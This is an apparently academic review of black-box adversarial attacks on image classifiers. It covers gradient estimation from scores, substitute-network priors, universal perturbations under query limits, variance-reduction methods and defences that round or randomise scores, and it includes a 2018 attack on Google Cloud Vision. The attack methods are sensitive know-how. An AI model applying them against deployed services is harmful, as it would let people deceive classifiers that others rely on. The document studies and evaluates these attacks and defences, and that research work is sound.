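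In an attack on an MNIST classifier, LAZOa needed about 40% of the queries that antithetic pairs needed to reach a first success, and LAZOb needed about 67%. Replacing two queries with one can at most halve the number of queries, so LAZOa must also have taken at least 20% fewer steps. Lower variance could explain this, but so could a larger step size, because Xiao and colleagues chose the step size separately for each method. When the methods used several directions per step and looked back over three earlier steps, they needed 38% and 55%. These results come from small images, where a few directions cover a fair share of the space.

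### Searching fewer dimensions

Searching in a random subspace doesn't save queries, even though the cosine is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ and so increases as $d$ decreases. If the attacker restricts the search to $m$ random dimensions, the part of the gradient inside them has a typical cosine of $\sqrt{m/d}$ with the whole gradient. Within the subspace, $n$ directions give a cosine of $\sqrt{n/m}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $m$. The product is $\sqrt{n/d}$, the same as in the full space.

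On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues gave each image a fixed set of random perpendicular directions and ran the bandit attack within their span, with at most 2,000 queries. Above about 500 dimensions, the failure rate and query counts barely changed. With 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, much as it did in the full 3,072-dimensional space. They took this as a sign that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image. The algebra supports only a weaker conclusion, that there are enough adversarial images for even a random subspace to contain some, but searching the subspace is no more efficient than searching the full space.

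Searching a smaller space helps only if that space captures a larger fraction of the gradient's squared length than its fraction of the image's dimensions. For the bandit attack on ImageNet, Yan and colleagues searched a 50×50 grid and enlarged the pattern to the size of the image. The grid has 7,500 values, or 2.8% of those in a 299×299 colour image, so it saves queries if smooth patterns capture more than 2.8% of the gradient's squared length. If they captured 25%, the attacker would need about one ninth as many directions to reach the same cosine similarity with the gradient, but that similarity could never exceed 0.5. Tiling, which copies each value across a block of pixels, works on the same principle.

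An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, can supply the smaller space instead. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean limit, Yan and colleagues list averages of 10,784 queries for ZOO and 5,378 for a version with an autoencoder. However, a smaller space can leave out changes the attacker needs. ZOO failed on the bagel image until it could use patterns larger than 32×32.

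### Directions from substitute networks

Subspace Attack, the method Yan and colleagues propose, takes its directions from substitute networks that the attacker already has. At each step, it picks one of these networks at random, computes that network's exact gradient at the current image, and uses the gradient as $u$ in the bandit update. The attacker still measures the slope on the real classifier, so a substitute gradient that points the wrong way wastes two queries but does little other harm.

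The gradients of a few substitute models span only a few dimensions. To get more variety, the attacker applies dropout, which changes a model's gradient by switching off a random part of the network. The share switched off starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to 50%.

Yan and colleagues used weak substitute models. For CIFAR-10, they trained five older networks on 2,000 images that were not used to train the attacked classifiers. For ImageNet, they trained three ResNets on about 75,000 images. The table gives median query counts and failure rates for untargeted attacks. The medians cover only successful attacks.

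| Classifier | NES | Bandits | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 (3.5%) | 266 (1.2%) | 60 (0.3%) |
| GDAS, CIFAR-10 | 800 (0.0%) | 128 (0.0%) | 58 (0.0%) |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 (5.1%) | 610 (1.2%) | 184 (0.7%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 800 (19.3%) | 222 (4.2%) | 96 (1.1%) |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 1,300 (38.5%) | 552 (12.1%) | 160 (4.2%) |
| SENet, ImageNet | 900 (17.9%) | 300 (6.4%) | 66 (1.9%) |

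Subspace Attack helps most on typical images. On the Wide ResNet, its median query count was less than a quarter of the bandit attack's, but the average fell only from 713 to 392. In targeted attacks on the same network, the median fell from 1,510 to 690 and the average from 5,003 to 4,360, so the hard images still took many queries. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, Subspace Attack failed on 2.6% of images and the bandit attack on 3.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The substitute models were not adversarially trained, so their gradients may have matched that network less well.

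Yan and colleagues also measured alignment directly, by projecting the Wide ResNet's true gradient onto the span of up to nine substitute gradients and recording the remainder. If the gradient has length 1 and the squared remainder is $r$, the best cosine available in the span is $\sqrt{1-r}$. A value of $r = 0.9$ would mean a cosine of 0.32, about as good as 300 random directions on CIFAR-10. The substitute gradients left smaller remainders than the same number of random directions, and attacks that used the substitute gradients failed less often.

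But better alignment within the search space doesn't always save queries. Yan and colleagues tried searching the space spanned by all five substitutes' gradients at every step, which contains a better direction than any one gradient. The attack took a median of 62 queries instead of 60, and the failure rate was the same, probably because the attacker doesn't know where in the space the better direction lies. If the five gradients are perpendicular, a random mixture of them has the same expected squared cosine as one picked at random.

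The dropout tests show the bias of a narrow prior most clearly. Without dropout, the attack took a median of 48 queries on the Wide ResNet, compared with 266 for the bandit attack, but it failed on 9.6% of images, eight times the bandit attack's rate. Dropout lowered the failure rate to 0.3% and raised the median to 60 queries. Adding random directions to the substitute gradients, which would also widen the search, didn't help much.

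Better substitutes reduced the need for this extra variety. When Yan and colleagues trained them on the same 50,000 images as the attacked classifier, the attack without dropout averaged 59 queries and failed on 1.4% of images. Full dropout raised the average to 111 queries and lowered the failure rate to 0.2%. Because the average excludes failed attacks, twelve additional successes per 1,000 images, at about 4,400 queries each, would account for the whole increase.

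Past attacks can also provide a prior. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict a good starting point for NATTACK from the original image. With 40 samples per step on ImageNet, this raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9%. The prediction only sets the starting point, so later samples can correct a poor one.

### Z-scores and a constant step size

Li and colleagues say z-scores let NATTACK converge with a constant step size (0.008 by default), whereas NES needed a more elaborate schedule. But they don't test NATTACK without z-scores or compare step sizes, and they had to change the step size for images on which the default settings failed.

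The closest thing to a test is an experiment that added three parts of NATTACK to NES, with z-scores last. Adding z-scores raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points against thermometer encoding with adversarial training and by 1.1 points against stochastic activation pruning. The experiment didn't test subtracting the mean separately from dividing by the standard deviation, and only the division makes step length independent of the loss's scale.

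If NES uses antithetic pairs, the directions in a batch add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. If it uses only the sign of the estimate, dividing by the standard deviation changes nothing. An attack with both features would behave identically with and without z-scores, so the modified NES must have lacked at least one of them, unless the gain was due to chance. Li and colleagues' formula for NES takes the sign but has no pairs. If they ran it that way, the 7.6-point gain came from subtracting the mean and is not evidence about step sizes. Isolating the effect would require running NATTACK with raw losses, with only the mean subtracted, with only the division, and with both, each at several constant step sizes.

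## Experiments on reducing variance across many images

A universal perturbation has to fool the classifier on images the attacker has never queried, so the attacker searches for it using a large sample of images. This adds noise that single-image attacks don't have. Some images are much harder to misclassify than others, so a probe may return a low loss because its direction was good or because its image was easy.

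### One loss for many images

Willmott and colleagues define the universal attack loss as an average. With the sign set for an attacker who minimises, it is

$$\bar L(\delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the shared perturbation and $L$ is any of the single-image losses.

The sign of an averaged margin does not show whether the attack has succeeded. If four images have margins of −6, 1, 1 and 1, the average is −0.75, although the classifier still gets three of them right. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, avoid this by setting negative margins to zero before averaging. The average in the example becomes 0.75, and the loss reaches zero only when the perturbation fools the classifier on all four images. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization via Variance Reduction method* (2018)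 uses a similar cut-off but adds the margins instead of averaging them, so doubling the number of images roughly doubles the attack term relative to the penalty on the perturbation's size.

For untargeted attacks, Willmott and colleagues use cross-entropy, which has no cut-off once an image is misclassified. This loss is nearly flat on images that are correctly classified with high confidence, so the images that the perturbation already fools can dominate the average gradient. Willmott and colleagues didn't compare cross-entropy with a margin loss.

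### Two images and one direction

Suppose image A has a margin of 2 and image B a margin of 8. A step along $+u$ lowers both margins by 0.5, and a step along $-u$ raises both by 0.5. The attacker estimates the effect of $+u$ as half the difference between two losses, so the correct estimate is −0.5.

| Queries | Loss at $+u$ | Loss at $-u$ | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+u$ on A, $-u$ on B | 1.5 | 8.5 | −3.5 |
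| $+u$ on B, $-u$ on A | 7.5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both on A | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both on B | 7.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

With one query per image, the estimate mostly reflects which image was harder, and in the second row it has the wrong sign. The first two rows average −0.5, so assigning images at random adds no bias, but averaging out the errors takes many images. Subtracting the mean loss of 5 from both queries doesn't change their difference. An antithetic pair on one image solves the problem because that image's starting loss cancels.

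Pairs can't remove differences in how images respond. If $+u$ lowered image A's margin by 0.5 and raised image B's by 0.3, the average effect would be −0.1, but a pair on A would give −0.5 and a pair on B would give +0.3, so the attacker still needs several images to estimate the average.

The earlier variance formula extends to this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the images' starting losses, $g$ the average gradient, and $v$ the average squared distance between one image's gradient and $g$. The attacker queries $M$ images once each, tests every direction on $B$ of them, and subtracts the average loss. If the losses are linear, the total variance is

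$$\frac{1}{M}\left[\frac{d\,s^2}{\sigma^2} + B(d+1)|g|^2 + (d+2)\,v\right]$$

With $d = 3072$, $\sigma = 0.01$, $|g| = 10$, $s = 3$ and $B = 1$, the first term in the brackets is about 900 times the second. Pairs remove the first term but require a second query on each image.

The first term doesn't depend on the batch size $B$. Testing a direction on more images makes its average loss more reliable, but fewer directions can be tested with the same number of images, and the two effects cancel. A larger batch only makes the second term worse. For random directions and a linear loss, an attacker using pairs should therefore draw a new direction for every image.

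A limit of two queries per image also changes how pairs compare with forward differences. On a single image, forward differences can reuse one baseline query, made at the current image, for many probes. With many images, each needs a separate baseline query, so both methods use two queries per direction and have the same variance for a linear loss.

### One or two queries per image

Willmott and colleagues limited the queries per image because a service could block a user who submits hundreds of near-copies of one image. This strict limit distinguishes their 2021 attacks from earlier universal attacks. They describe the attacks as the first universal ones to use only queries, but *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) had already presented one that used labels alone, and Liu and colleagues had presented one that used scores.

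Both attacks search for a small tile of pixel values and repeat it across the image. With one query per image, the attacker uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

1. Draw a population of tiles from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Add each tile to a fresh batch of images, query each image once, and average the losses.
3. Rank the tiles by average loss.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the better tiles, adjust the step size, and widen the distribution along directions that have worked.

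Willmott and colleagues chose CMA-ES partly because ranking is robust to noisy losses. Ranking limits how much one very hard image can affect the search, but it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty. In the two-image example, ranking also puts $-u$ first when $-u$ is tested on the easier image. The untargeted attacks used 150 tiles per round and tested each on only one image, so every comparison was between tiles tested on different images.

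Large steps reduce the problem, because they increase a tile's effect on the loss but not the differences between images. CMA-ES started with a step size of 0.03 on ImageNet, where the limit on any pixel change was 0.05. The algorithm returns the tile with the best score in the last round, but that tile may have scored best because it was tested on the easiest image. Returning the centre of the search distribution would avoid this.

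Evolutionary searches have seldom been used for universal attacks, according to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

With two queries per image, the attacker measures antithetic pairs. It tests each direction on ten images and averages the results over several directions. It then combines that average with the previous running estimate, weighting the two equally, and steps by the sign of the result. Each success rate in the table is the median of five attacks, measured on separate images that the classifier labels correctly.

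| Classifier | Images queried | One query each | Two queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| Small network, MNIST | 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| Small network, MNIST | 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40,000 | 67.45% | 71.45% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 40,000 | 60.95% | 64.62% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 40,000 | 67.45% | 76.87% |
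| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 40,000 | 72.39% | 64.08% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 40,000 | 21.95% | 45.77% |

Two queries per image gave better results everywhere except on DenseNet-161, but these tests don't isolate the effect of pairing. Both attacks used the same number of images, so the paired attack made twice as many queries (80,000 instead of 40,000 on ImageNet). The optimiser also changed, and the ImageNet tiles grew from 27 values to 192. Any of these differences could account for the four-point improvement on ResNet-50. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of queries, or run CMA-ES on paired losses.

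Besides any noise, the gap on MNIST was large after 500 images because CMA-ES, with 150 tiles per round, had completed only three rounds, while the paired attack had tested 50 directions for a tile of just 49 values. The paired attack's step size was 1 and the limit on each value was 0.3, so a single step took nearly every value to the edge of its range, and one good gradient estimate could almost complete the attack. With 60,000 images, the gap shrank to 6.7 points.

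### Targeted universal attacks

For targeted attacks, Willmott and colleagues used their difference of two cross-entropies as the loss. One version of this loss doesn't need the correct label, so the attacker can query any images. This matters because the targeted attacks used far more images than the untargeted ones.

With 4 million queries for each target class, the paired attack made ResNet-50 classify 51.92% of the test images as a terrapin, 44.45% as an ocarina and 51.33% as panpipes. CMA-ES was so slow that it was run only for the ocarina, where it reached 20.57% after 40 million queries. Again the attacks differed in both optimiser and query count, and they also differed in tile size, with 3,072 values for the paired attack and 1,200 for CMA-ES. But CMA-ES did worse with ten times as many queries, so the paired attack's advantage can't come from more queries.

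Willmott and colleagues put the extra ImageNet data at 14 million images, so 40 million queries can't all have gone to different images unless crops or altered copies count as new ones. The abstract's success rate of 66% for two queries per image on ImageNet also doesn't match the three results for ResNet-50, which are all well below it. The closest match is the MNIST average of 66.8%.

The target class mattered more than the number of queries per image. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 28.3% with one query per image and 51.9% with two, but with two queries it ranged from 14.0% for horse to 83.5% for frog. On MNIST it ranged from 1.9% for the digit 1 to 100% for the digit 8. CMA-ES found no successful targeted perturbation on MNIST.

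### Correcting a batch with a snapshot

An attacker with no limit on queries per image can query the same set of images repeatedly. Each step usually uses a small batch, so the gradient estimate depends on which images are drawn. *Double Variance Reduction* (Di, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this sampling variance from the variance that random directions add. Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), designed for exact gradients, reduces the sampling variance. ZO-SVRG, Liu and colleagues' version, replaces those gradients with estimates from scores.

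1. Save the current perturbation as a snapshot, $\tilde\delta$, and estimate its gradient $\hat g(\tilde\delta)$ over all the images.
2. At each of the next $m$ steps, pick a batch $I$ and estimate its gradient at both the current perturbation and the snapshot.
3. Move against the corrected estimate
$$\hat g_I(\delta) - \hat g_I(\tilde\delta) + \hat g(\tilde\delta)$$
4. After $m$ steps, take a new snapshot.

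To see why this works with exact gradients, suppose the slopes for two images are 3 and 1 at the snapshot, averaging 2. A few steps later they are 2.8 and 0.9, averaging 1.85. An attacker who draws only the first image would measure 2.8, but the correction gives $2.8 - 3 + 2 = 1.8$. With the second image, it gives 1.9. The error falls from 0.95 to 0.05 because the difference between the images has barely changed since the snapshot.

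Noise from random directions is harder to remove. If the attacker uses the same directions at both points, most of the noise in the first two terms cancels, but the snapshot's noise remains in every step until the next snapshot. Fresh directions at each point would add more noise. With ten images and ten directions for each, the snapshot uses 100 directions. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, the cosine between the snapshot's gradient estimate and the true gradient would be about 0.34, even if all ten images had the same gradient.

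Liu and colleagues' convergence bounds show both the benefit and the limit. After $T$ steps, the bound on the squared gradient length is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$ for plain descent. For ZO-SVRG with one direction per image, it is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{T} + \frac{1}{b}$$

where $b$ is the batch size. The first term falls faster than the bound for plain descent, but the second stays however long the attack runs. Using $q$ directions per image divides the second term by $q$, up to a maximum of $d$, and costs $q$ times as many queries. It disappears if every step uses all the images, but then the method is ordinary gradient descent.

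### The 2018 test on MNIST

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten images of one digit, with batches of five and a new snapshot every ten steps. Each image's loss was the log-probability margin, cut off at zero, plus the squared size of the change to the image. The shared perturbation was added before a hyperbolic tangent that kept pixels in range, so the pixel changes differed slightly between images.

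| Method | Queries to reach the same attack loss | Smallest average $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 1 | 5.22 |
| ZO-SVRG, 10 directions | about 30 times as many | 4.91 |
| ZO-SVRG, 20 directions | about 77 times as many | 3.91 |
| ZO-SVRG, 30 directions | about 380 times as many | 3.67 |

If plain descent used one direction per image, a ZO-SVRG step would use about 12, 23 or 34 times as many queries, including its share of the snapshot. ZO-SVRG needed 30, 77 and 380 times as many queries to reach that loss, so it must also have taken more steps. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe its convergence as faster, perhaps because it reached lower losses later in the run.

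The final perturbation was up to 30% smaller, which may matter to an attacker who can make enough queries. But Liu and colleagues compared the methods by number of steps, so ZO-SVRG used many more queries to shrink the perturbation. They didn't report how small plain descent could make the perturbation with the same number of queries.

They did compare the methods with equal numbers of queries on a different problem, predicting whether a material conducts electricity from 145 chemical features. After 7.3 million queries, plain descent had a test error of 12.56%, ZO-SVRG with one direction 11.18%, and ZO-SVRG with several directions 15.26%. With one direction, snapshots led to about seven fewer errors on the 500 test materials, but adding directions raised the error above that of plain descent.

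*Improved Zeroth-Order Variance Reduced Algorithms and Analysis for Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) called it an open question whether any variance-reduced zeroth-order method could beat plain descent on both queries and convergence rate. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) lets the attacker set the batch size and number of directions separately, and its tests include universal perturbations. It reports that its method performs best among variance-reduced methods for a given number of queries, but this doesn't establish an advantage over plain descent.

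Momentum also reuses old estimates, but without returning to a snapshot. In a universal attack on 100 images, Chen and colleagues found that ZO-AdaMM, which uses momentum, reached a smaller perturbation in fewer steps than the other gradient-estimation methods they tried.

### Snapshots when there is only one image

Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, tested snapshots on MNIST images attacked one at a time. Because each attack involved a single image, there was no noise from differences between images, and the snapshot could help only with noise from random directions. They used the 2018 method ZO-SZVR-G, which resembles ZO-SVRG but aims to reduce both kinds of noise. Each step used 20 directions, and a snapshot every ten steps used 100.

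Across 100 images with ten runs each, ZO-SZVR-G on average lowered the loss faster per step than plain descent but ended with a higher loss. It also needed many more queries. With forward differences at both points, each step uses about 52 queries, including a share of the snapshot's queries, compared with 21 for plain descent. The higher final loss is consistent with the snapshot's noise persisting from step to step, though Ruan and colleagues didn't test this.

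The proposed method reduces noise by learning from attacks on other images. A small recurrent network, trained on 100 images, uses the previous gradient estimate and the previous step to predict which pixels should get larger random changes. On 100 new images, plain descent using these random changes converged faster and reached a lower final loss than either alternative. Its gradient estimates also had a higher cosine similarity with the true gradient.

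The network's predictions introduce bias, because the attacker rarely tests pixels predicted to be unimportant. Using the predictions more often sped up the attack but raised the final loss, so Ruan and colleagues chose randomly between them and ordinary Gaussian directions, using each about half the time. Training the network also requires gradients, or enough queries to estimate them one coordinate at a time, and the query comparison does not account for this training.

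### Sparse universal perturbations

Noise does extra damage when the attacker may change only a few pixel values. Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2024), in *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding*, study attacks that keep the $k$ largest values of the perturbation after each step and set the rest to zero. This is hard thresholding. A noisy estimate can make the attacker keep the wrong values, and the thresholding itself can move the perturbation away from the best sparse solution. If that solution has $k^*$ non-zero values, the squared distance to it can grow by a factor of up to

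$$1 + \frac{2\sqrt{k^*}}{\sqrt{k - k^*}}$$

With $k = 60$ and $k^* = 15$, this is about 2.15.

The earlier analysis of plain descent with hard thresholding required a minimum number of random directions to guarantee convergence. Yuan and colleagues prove that variance reduction removes this requirement, although the number of directions still affects how fast the method converges. Their proof assumes that the loss curves upwards along sparse directions, which may not be true of a neural network's loss.

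The experiments used sets of ten CIFAR-10 images from one class, changed at most 60 of 3,072 values and stopped after about 600 queries. Besides snapshots, they included SAGA, which stores the latest gradient estimate for each image, and SARAH, which keeps updating one estimate with the change since the previous step. The table gives the number of images whose printed labels changed.

| Method | Airplanes fooled | Birds fooled |
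|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 5 | 2 |
| All ten images at every step | 4 | 6 |
| Snapshots | 4 | 3 |
| SAGA | 4 | 6 |
| SARAH | 6 | 4 |

According to the text, SARAH fooled seven airplanes, but the printed labels show six. Three airplanes changed label under every method and two under none, so the ranking for that class depends on only five images. SAGA reached the lowest average loss on the airplanes but fooled fewer of them than plain descent did, which can happen because lowering the average margin does not necessarily move more images across the decision boundary.

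Using all ten images at every step did as well as SAGA on the birds, even though 600 queries allowed only about five such steps. Variance reduction may help at these small budgets, but with ten images per class and learning rates tuned separately for each method, the differences are too small to show which form of it works best.

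## Incomplete, rounded and deliberately altered scores

The attacks described so far rely on an exact score for every class. Many services return only a few scores, or round them, and some proposed defences change the scores on purpose. A loss computed from these scores may be undefined, constant or misleading.

### Which losses the top classes allow

Suppose a service returns probabilities for only the $k$ highest-scoring classes. Each loss needs a different set of them.

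| Loss | Scores the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | Original class |
| Untargeted margin | Original class and its strongest rival |
| Untargeted difference-of-logits ratio | Three highest classes |
| Targeted cross-entropy | Target class |
| Targeted margin | Target class and its strongest rival |

An untargeted attacker loses little when the classifier returns only its top scores. The original class has the highest score until the attack succeeds, so the top two scores are enough to compute the margin. The top score alone is enough if it is a true probability with enough decimal places, because the attacker can compute $\log p_y - \log(1 - p_y)$, which is the logit margin with a soft maximum over the other classes.

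A targeted attacker has a harder problem because the target usually starts far down the list. In the bagel image used to test ZOO, the target "grand piano" had a probability of 0.0006%, less than the average for the classes below the top two. If the service leaves the target out, the attacker cannot compute $\log p_t$ and knows only that $p_t$ is no larger than the smallest returned probability. Using that limit in place of $p_t$ is misleading, because raising the score of whichever class is in $k$-th place lowers the loss without helping the target. Using a fixed small number instead makes the cross-entropy the same for every probe.

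### Starting from an image of the target class

Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their partial-information attack with a photograph of the target class, so the target's score is visible from the first query. The attack then gradually turns the photograph into the original image.

1. Clip the photograph so that no value differs from the original image by more than 0.5.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's probability with NES, and take a step that raises it.
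3. If the target drops out of the top $k$, try a shorter step. If even the shortest fails, loosen the limit a little and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise tighten the limit by 0.001 and repeat, until it reaches 0.05 and the classifier still predicts the target.

The printed condition for tightening the limit is that the target's rank must be below $k$. This is impossible when $k = 1$, so the intended condition is presumably a rank of at most $k$.

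Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which the service returns only the top class and its probability. The attacker can then see the target's probability only while the target is the predicted class, so the attacker tries to move closer to the original image while keeping the margin loss below zero throughout. This reverses the usual problem with flat losses. The gradients of both $p_t$ and $\log p_t$ are small at the start, when the photograph has a high $p_t$, and they grow as the tightening limit pushes the image towards the boundary.

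On 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries, about 4.3 times the median for NES with full scores under the same limit of 0.05. Much of the increase comes from the schedule. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries at 50 per gradient estimate, even if every step works.

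When the classifier returns only labels, the attacker has no probability to raise, so Ilyas and colleagues use a measure of how stable the label is instead. They make 50 copies of an image, change each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.001, and score each copy by the target's position in the returned list. When the list has one entry, the average score amounts to the share of copies that the classifier assigns to the target. The attacker then uses this share in place of $p_t$.

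The label-only version succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. This is about 54 times the partial-information median, close to the factor of 50 expected from replacing every query with 50 copies. The substitute is also a poor loss. Well inside the target's region, all 50 copies get the same label, so the share doesn't change. The share does change at the boundary, but the random choice of copies gives it a standard deviation of about seven percentage points there.

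### Google Cloud Vision in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looks like a group of skiers. The service labelled this image "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests.

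The service returned a list whose length varied between images, and Google didn't publish the full set of labels. The scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, and they didn't sum to one, so the attacker couldn't use the identities that turn log-probabilities into logit margins. The labels also overlapped. "Dog-like mammal" came second at 87%, and an attacker who used a margin would have wasted queries trying to push it below "dog". Raising the target's own score avoids both problems.

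This demonstration used one image and a 2018 version of the service, and the paper gives no query count for it. The result shows that the attack could work with an incomplete list of unexplained scores, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would work against the service today.

### How rounding erases the difference between two probes

Rounding removes information in a different way. For example, in the classifier with logits of 8, 3 and 1, let the first class be the original and the third the target. Two probes on opposite sides of the image change the first logit to 8.1 and 7.9.

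| Loss and precision | First probe | Second probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted margin, exact | 5.10 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| Untargeted margin, three decimals | 5.11 | 4.95 | 0.16 |
| Untargeted margin, two decimals | 4.60 | 4.60 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, exact | 7.11 | 6.91 | 0.20 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, three decimals | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, two decimals | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

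When the service rounds scores to two decimals, it returns 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00 for both probes, so the estimated slope is zero. The targeted loss fails sooner because it depends on a smaller probability.

A random search has the same problem because it rejects candidates that leave the loss unchanged. If only the first logit changes, the margin has to fall by about 0.7 before any of the rounded scores changes, so the search would discard a step that lowered it by 0.5. Repeating the query doesn't help, since the service rounds the same way every time. The attacker needs larger probes, which measure the slope at the current image less accurately.

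### Why a baseline can't remove fresh noise

Random errors can be averaged away, but small probes amplify them. Suppose each query returns the loss plus an error $\xi$ that has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ and is drawn afresh every time. With a baseline $b$, one probe gives

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x + \sigma u) + \xi - b}{\sigma}\, u$$

The error contributes $\xi u / \sigma$. This averages to zero, so it adds no bias, but its expected squared length is

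$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}|u|^2 = \frac{d\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The attacker estimates the slope by dividing the change in loss by $\sigma$, which also divides the error by $\sigma$. A smaller probe reduces the change in loss but not the error.

A baseline works on the offset $f(x)$ because the offset is the same in every query. Fresh noise isn't. The baseline has to be independent of the probe it corrects, so it contains no information about that probe's $\xi$. If the baseline has an error of its own, $c$, then

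$$\mathbb{E}[(\xi - c)^2] = \tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[c^2]$$

which is never less than $\tau^2$. A poor baseline makes things worse. If the attacker reads the loss at the current image once and subtracts it from every probe, then $c$ also has variance $\tau^2$ and the added variance doubles. The average of the other probes' losses has a much smaller error. An antithetic pair doesn't cancel the noise either, because each side gets its own draw. It would cancel only if the service used the same draw for both.

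With a good baseline and a linear loss, the noise multiplies the number of queries needed for a given cosine by about

$$1 + \left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma |g|}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma|g|$ is the typical change in loss across a probe. In the running example this change is 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore doubles the number of queries, and noise of 0.5 multiplies it by 26.

### Random noise on the input

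Qin and colleagues studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise to every submitted image before classifying it. If the noise on each value has standard deviation $\nu$, the loss of a locally linear classifier varies by about $\nu|g|$. Substituting this for $\tau$ cancels the gradient, and the factor becomes $1 + (\nu/\sigma)^2$. If the baseline is a single noisy reading of the current image, the factor is $1 + 2(\nu/\sigma)^2$.

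Qin and colleagues reached the same ratio by a different route. In their convergence analysis, the bound on the number of queries grows with $(\nu/\sigma + 1/\sqrt{2})^2$. This is only an upper bound on the queries an attacker needs, as *Dashed Line Defense* points out, and a defender needs a lower bound. The linear calculation and the experiments still suggest that the ratio matters. When $\nu$ and $\sigma$ were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

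The noise also makes accept-or-reject searches keep bad changes and discard good ones. For a linear loss and random Gaussian directions, the chance of a wrong decision is $\arctan(\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\sigma)/\pi$ if the attacker measures both images afresh. This is 30% when the noise and the step are the same size, and approaches 50% as the noise grows. If the search stores its best loss instead, noise can make the stored value too low, and later images then have to beat a value lower than the current image's true loss.

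The defence can also change the predicted label, which lowers accuracy. With $\nu = 0.02$, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet one. The table gives untargeted success rates within 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned the size of the attacker's probes and the number of repeated queries for each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, noise |
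|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Bandits | 97.0% | 52.2% | 98.0% | 46.4% |
| SignHunter | 97.0% | 77.4% | 97.0% | 68.6% |
| Square Attack | 98.0% | 88.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| SimBA | 96.0% | 45.1% | 71.9% | 38.8% |

SimBA is vulnerable to added noise because it takes small steps, whereas Square Attack starts with large ones. Training the classifier on noisy images allows the defender to add more noise. After this fine-tuning, with $\nu = 0.05$, NES succeeded on 48.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and Square Attack on 62.2%, while the classifier's accuracy was 92.4%.

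### Random logit scaling

In *Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, the defender leaves the image unchanged and multiplies all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn separately for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. This preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label never changes.

The log-probability margin becomes $m$ times its true value. Two images with margins of 5.0 and 4.9 could appear to have margins of 10.0 and 29.4 if $m$ were 2 for the first and 6 for the second. The noise is proportional to the margin, so it is largest on confidently classified images and shrinks near the boundary. For $m$ between 0.5 and 10 and a margin of 5, the noise is about 26 times the typical change across a probe in the running example, which multiplies the number of queries by nearly 700. At a margin of 0.1, the noise adds only about 27% to the number of queries.

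An accept-or-reject search can get stuck when a small value of $m$ makes the stored loss unusually low. Suppose the stored loss comes from a query with $m = 0.594$, the expected minimum after 100 draws. A new image whose true margin is 2% lower beats that loss only if its own $m$ is below 0.606. The probability of this is about 1%, so the search almost always rejects the better image.

The reported results are consistent with this explanation. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 10,000 queries, scaling by a factor between 0.5 and 10 reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 59.6%, SignHunter from 100% to 24.5% and NES from 99.3% to 57.8%. When the range was 0.5 to 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 48.5% of the images, and its successes took 14 queries on average. Most successful attacks therefore finished before the search could get stuck.

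NES still succeeded on 79.4% of images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which is better than the calculation for a margin of 5 would suggest. Some images already have small margins, and a perturbation of 0.05 per value can change some labels with little information from the scores. A control attack that ignored the scores would show how many labels change this way.

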